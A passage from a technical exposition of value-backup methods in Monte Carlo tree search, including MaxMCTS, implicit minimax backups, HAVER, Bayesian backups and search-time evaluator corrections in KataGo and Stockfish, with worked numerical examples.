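Suppose a simulation tries a poor action and returns 0.20, in a position where the best action averages 0.70. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the position backs up 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.40. If the best action one level higher averages 0.65, that position backs up 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.50. The poor result loses 40% of its weight at every level, so exploration deep in the tree has little effect on the root. An unusually good result fades in the same way, but the maximum can still select an average that is high by luck.

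The researchers tested this rule, MaxMCTS($\lambda$), on 12 problems from an international planning competition, with 10,000 simulations before each action and 1,000 runs per method. The best $\lambda$ ranged from 0 in a problem about scheduling elevators to 1 in one about teaching skills. The rule was usually the best of all the methods with the right $\lambda$ and the worst with the wrong one. A variant that computes its weights from the discount factor, and so needs no tuning, matched or beat the mean backup in all 12 problems, with a significant improvement in three.

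In these tests the search tried all actions equally often. This makes the mean backup look worse than it would in a game program, where most visits go to strong moves. The elevator problem is an exception, because the maximum backup remained much better there when Khandelwal and colleagues switched to the standard selection rule. All 12 problems have a single player and use simulated rewards instead of a value network.

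### Keeping two kinds of score apart

A program with both playouts and a handwritten evaluator can back up each in its own way. Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups*, store two values for every position. One is the usual average of simulation results. The other starts as the evaluator's score and changes by a max backup whenever the tree below it grows. The selection rule replaces the average of a move with

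$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, v(s,a),$$

where $v(s,a)$ is the minimax value and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If a move has an average of +0.30, a minimax value of −0.20 and an $\alpha$ of 0.4, the search treats it as worth +0.10. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The method can reduce shared errors as well as noise, because playouts and a formula probably misjudge different positions. If each has a lasting error of 5 points in the positions below a move and the two errors are independent, a mixture with $\alpha = 0.4$ has an error of $5\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2}$, or 3.6 points. This advantage shrinks the more they misjudge the same positions.

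The researchers measured playing strength in three board games, usually with one second per move and 1,000 games per comparison. In Kalah, the new program beat the old one for values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5. In Breakthrough, where pawn-like pieces race across a chessboard, both programs used the same improved playouts, and the new one won 82.3% of its games with $\alpha = 0.4$. Against a program that mixed in the evaluator's score of the next position without minimax search, it won 67.8%, so taking maximums accounts for some of the gain.

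The implicit minimax program also played against a version of the maximum backup that Coulom had considered, which uses the mean until a position has a certain number of visits and the maximum after that. It won 81.9% of games when its opponent switched at 100 visits and 63.6% when its opponent switched at 10,000. The early switch's very poor result fits Coulom's measurements, in which the maximum was far too high in small searches.

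The method helped less when the program already had good knowledge. In Lines of Action, a game about connecting one's pieces, it won 59.9% of games with $\alpha = 0.2$ when the program had no other guidance for choosing moves. When both versions also had a bonus for promising types of move, it won 50.6% of 32,000 games. Lanctot and colleagues found no significant improvement in Chinese Checkers or the card game Hearts.

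They had expected the method to help with traps, moves that look good until a refutation appears several plies later. But it did not solve endgame positions in Lines of Action any faster, and they could not construct an example of such a trap in Breakthrough. They now suspect that the minimax values capture short-term tactics that playouts miss, while the playouts provide longer-term information. The wins are not enough to tell whether the values at the root became less biased. The results also do not apply directly to a program whose only evaluator is a network, because both values would then contain the same network's errors, and the max backup would pick out the largest.

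### Better estimates of the highest average

A search program can back up values using statistical methods for estimating the highest of several unknown averages, such as the double estimator from Q-learning. The program assigns the simulations below each move alternately to two records, uses the first record to pick the best move, and backs up that move's average from the second.

This works for independent noise, but it causes the underestimate described earlier for Q-learning. It hardly reduces errors shared by the scores below a move, because both records contain them. In the earlier example, 30 equal chess moves have 100 scores each, with single-score errors of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5 between scores below the same move. Taking the highest average gives an overestimate of 7.3 points. With two records of 50 scores each, the backed-up value is still 7.2 points too high. If the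 errors were independent, it would be correct on average.

Nguyen, Barrett and Jun (2025), in *HAVER*, start from the observation that several moves often have almost the same value. Averaging those moves reduces the noise and costs little accuracy. Their method has three steps:

1. For each move, it subtracts a safety margin from the average. The margin is larger for moves with fewer results. The move with the highest remainder, called the highest lower confidence bound, becomes the reference move.
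2. It selects all moves whose average is at least the reference move's lower bound. It leaves out moves whose margin is more than one and a half times as large as the reference move's.
3. It returns the average of the selected moves, weighted by their numbers of results.

The invented example below uses a safety margin of one divided by the square root of the number of visits, which is about two standard errors for playouts that end in a win or a loss.

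| Move | Visits | Average score | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| B | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| C | 300 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| D | 100 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Move B is the reference. C qualifies because its average, 0.58, is above 0.55. D is excluded because its average is too low, and A because it has too few visits. The estimate is the weighted average of B and C, 0.591. A max backup would return 0.62, based on only 25 playouts, and a mean backup would return 0.575.

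The guarantee compares the method with an oracle, an imaginary estimator that always reports the average result of the truly best move. Apart from logarithmic factors, the new method's mean squared error is never larger than the oracle's, and it can be smaller. If ten moves tie for best and have equally many results, with enough results the method's mean squared error is about a tenth of the oracle's, because it averages all ten. Taking the highest average has no such guarantee, since its error can depend on the move with the fewest results.

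The margins in the proof are far wider than those in the table. With three moves, 100 playouts each and results of 0 or 1, the formula gives a margin of about 1.1, which is more than the whole range of scores, so every move would qualify and the method would return the plain average. The margin falls to 0.1 only at about 22,000 playouts per move. The guarantee therefore describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it is of little use for judging a search with a few hundred visits per move.

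The researchers compared the method, using estimated variances, with several others. One test simulated 50 online advertisements, each shown 500 times with a click rate between 0.2% and 0.5%, so a typical advertisement got one or two clicks. The new method had the lowest mean squared error. It became more accurate as the number of advertisements grew, while using the highest average as the estimate became less accurate.

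Nguyen and colleagues tested their backup in tree search on a version of FrozenLake in which the agent always moves in the chosen direction. It earned more reward than either the mean or the maximum at every search size, from 32 to 256 simulations on the 4×4 grid and from 600 to 1,000 on the 8×8 grid. This is a small test without an opponent or a value network. They also assume that each move's results are independent and always follow the same distribution, but neither assumption holds in a growing tree. They leave relaxing the second assumption to future work.

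### Passing distributions up the tree

The methods so far store one or two numbers for each position. A Bayesian backup stores a probability distribution over the position's true value, so the search can carry uncertainty up to the root. *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Tesauro, Rajan and Segal, 2012) develops such a method for searches with playouts.

Each leaf begins with a prior distribution, and every playout updates it. For wins and losses, a uniform prior is equivalent to one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. A leaf that has won three playouts out of three then has an expected value of 4/5 instead of 1. Smith and Winkler recommended the same kind of shrinkage to counter the optimizer's curse.

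The parent's distribution follows from those of its successors. If the values are independent, the best of them lies below $x$ only if all of them do, so the probabilities multiply:

$$C_{\max}(x) = \prod_i C_i(x),$$

where $C_i(x)$ is the probability that successor $i$ is worth less than $x$. With two moves that each have a 70% chance of being worth less than 0.6, the position is worth less than 0.6 with a probability of 49%. At the opponent's positions, the program does the same calculation for the minimum.

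Multiplying whole distributions is slow, so the researchers replaced each with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. For two moves with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and correlation $\rho$, the expected maximum is

$$\mu_1\Phi(d) + \mu_2\Phi(-d) + \sigma_m\varphi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma_m}, \qquad \sigma_m^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

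If one move has an estimated value of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has an estimated value of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected maximum is 0.574, assuming the values are independent. This is higher than either mean because the second move may be the better one. If the distributions are right, 0.574 is the average true value of the position, not an overestimate. However, a program that must choose now can expect only 0.55, the value of the move that looks better.

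The researchers compared the method with UCT, which averages playout results, on artificial trees where each leaf had a fixed, randomly chosen probability of winning. They counted how many playouts each method needed before the average regret of its preferred move fell to 0.01. They used two sets of trees, and the program's prior matched the distribution of the leaves' win probabilities in only one of them.

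| Depth | Moves per position | Averaging, correct prior | Bayesian, correct prior | Averaging, wrong prior | Bayesian, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 480 | 290 | 1,990 | 1,240 |
| 2 | 20 | 13,390 | 3,090 | 49,210 | 15,650 |
| 4 | 5 | 7,330 | 2,670 | 25,170 | 11,720 |
| 5 | 5 | over 1,000,000 | 8,330 | 78,890 | 33,900 |

Averaging does not use the prior, so its results differ between the two halves of the table only because the leaves differ. The Bayesian method needed fewer playouts in every case, and its advantage grew with the width and depth of the tree. The advantage was also large in trees whose positions had different numbers of moves.

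Each playout takes longer with the Bayesian method because it needs extra calculations. The researchers measured the speed of both methods and adjusted the results for playouts that take 0.1 milliseconds each. For two-ply trees with 20 moves, the Bayesian method would then reach the target in about 0.7 seconds and averaging in about 1.6. If playouts took no time, averaging would be faster, at 0.2 seconds against 0.4. The Bayesian method therefore suits slow evaluators, such as large value networks.

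Better values accounted for only part of the gain. The strongest version also used each move's standard deviation in its exploration term, so it searched uncertain positions more. When Tesauro and colleagues used UCT to choose the playouts and the Bayesian values only to choose the final move, the program did substantially worse than the full method.

Coulom had already objected in 2006 to backing up distributions in this way, arguing that the errors of different moves are not independent. In the example above, a correlation of 0.9 gives an expected maximum of 0.557, so a program that assumes independence would overestimate the position by 1.7 points. The artificial trees cannot reveal this problem because their leaves are independent by design. The formula can account for correlations, but only if the program knows them. In Go, the researchers tried crude estimates, such as one correlation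 for the whole game, and found no advantage over UCT.

Using a network would be harder because its score comes without a measure of uncertainty. The program would need an estimate of how large the network's errors usually are in similar positions.

### Corrections learned during the search

Two strong game programs correct the evaluator's scores while they search. Searching the positions below a leaf gives the program a second, usually more accurate score for that leaf, which it can compare with the evaluator's. If the evaluator scored several positions of one kind too high, it will probably score the next one too high as well, so the program can lower that score before using it.

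KataGo's version is subtree value bias correction, which groups positions by the latest moves and the pattern of stones around the last one. For each group, it compares the network's scores with the averages the search found below those positions, and subtracts part of the typical difference from the group's scores. Stockfish's version, correction history, keeps tables for features such as the arrangement of the pawns. When a search returns a value that differs from the evaluator's score, the program records the difference, with more weight for deeper searches, and adjusts the scores of later positions with the same feature.

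Suppose that a single score has a typical error of 5 points, which combines two independent parts. All positions with the same pawn structure share one part, typically 3 points, and the other part, typically 4 points, varies independently between positions. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total. Suppose also that the program has searched ten such positions and each search found the true value. The average difference between the scores and the true values then estimates the shared part with a typical error of $4/\sqrt{10}$, or 1.3 points. Smith and Winkler's method shrinks this estimate toward zero by applying only 85% of it. This correction could reduce the shared error from 3 points to about 1.2.

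| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one score | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Typical error of an average of 100 scores | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The correction improves a single score only a little, but it improves the average of many scores a lot because it removes the part of the error that averaging cannot. For the same reason, it should help a search with mean backups more as the search grows.

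The method works only when the search is more accurate than the evaluator. In the earlier example, a network scored every closed position 10 points too high. If all positions below a closed position are also closed, the search returns the same inflated value and the program corrects nothing. The program can correct an error only if some lines lead out of the positions that the evaluator misjudges, for instance to a capture or the end of the game.

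Positions in a group must also have similar errors. The rings that beat KataGo cover a large part of the board, so grouping positions by the stones near the last move probably carries little of what the search learns about one ring over to other positions with the same ring. Broad groups collect data faster but mix positions with different errors, and narrow groups may never collect enough data.

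With max backups, a one-ply search returns a value that is too high for the player to move, even if the evaluator is unbiased. A table that records the difference between this value and the evaluator's score would raise later scores, as if the evaluator underrated such positions. The bias would then feed back into the scores that produced it, as it does in Q-learning, although the alternation between players should limit it.

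### Choosing the move at the end

When the search stops, the program can play the move with the highest average, the one with the most visits, or the one with the highest lower confidence bound. The third rule uses the same kind of safety margin as HAVER, and the Go programs Leela Zero and KataGo use versions of it. In the table with moves A to D, the first rule picks A, although its 25 playouts are weak evidence, and the other two pick B.

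The rules differ more when the search's preferred move changes late. In the earlier example of a refuted move with 800 visits, the averages of the move and its rival crossed about 600 visits after the search found the refutation, but the most-visits rule switched to the rival only after about 1,800. The lower-bound rule switches between these two points. Suppose the search turns to the rival, which has 200 visits and an average of 0.60, after the first move has had 650 more visits and its average has fallen to 0.586. With the margin used above, the lower-bound rule switches when the rival has about 620 visits, about 1,100 visits after the refutation.

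Choosing the move with the highest average responds fastest to new results but is the most exposed to the optimizer's curse. Choosing the most-visited move is less sensitive to luck, since a move needs a long run of good scores to collect many visits, but it can select a move that the search has already refuted. Choosing the move with the highest lower bound is a compromise, and its advantage depends on the size of the margin subtracted from the average. A margin of zero gives the highest-average rule, and a very large one favours the move with the most visits.

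Nguyen and colleagues also proved that estimating a value by the average of the move with the highest lower bound gives a mean squared error of the same order as the oracle's, apart from logarithmic factors. This supports using the rule for the reported score as well as for the move. The proof again assumes that the results are independent and that their number does not depend on their values, but a tree search gives more visits to moves that score well.

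A lower confidence bound computed from visit counts also subtracts far too small a margin when the scores share errors. If each score has a typical error of 5 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 10,000 scores has a typical error of 3.5 points. A program that assumes independent errors would calculate 0.05 and subtract a margin of only 0.1 points. It would treat a small lead as certain even if the network misjudges every position below the move. The other two rules don't correct such an error either, because the overrated move has both a high average and many visits.
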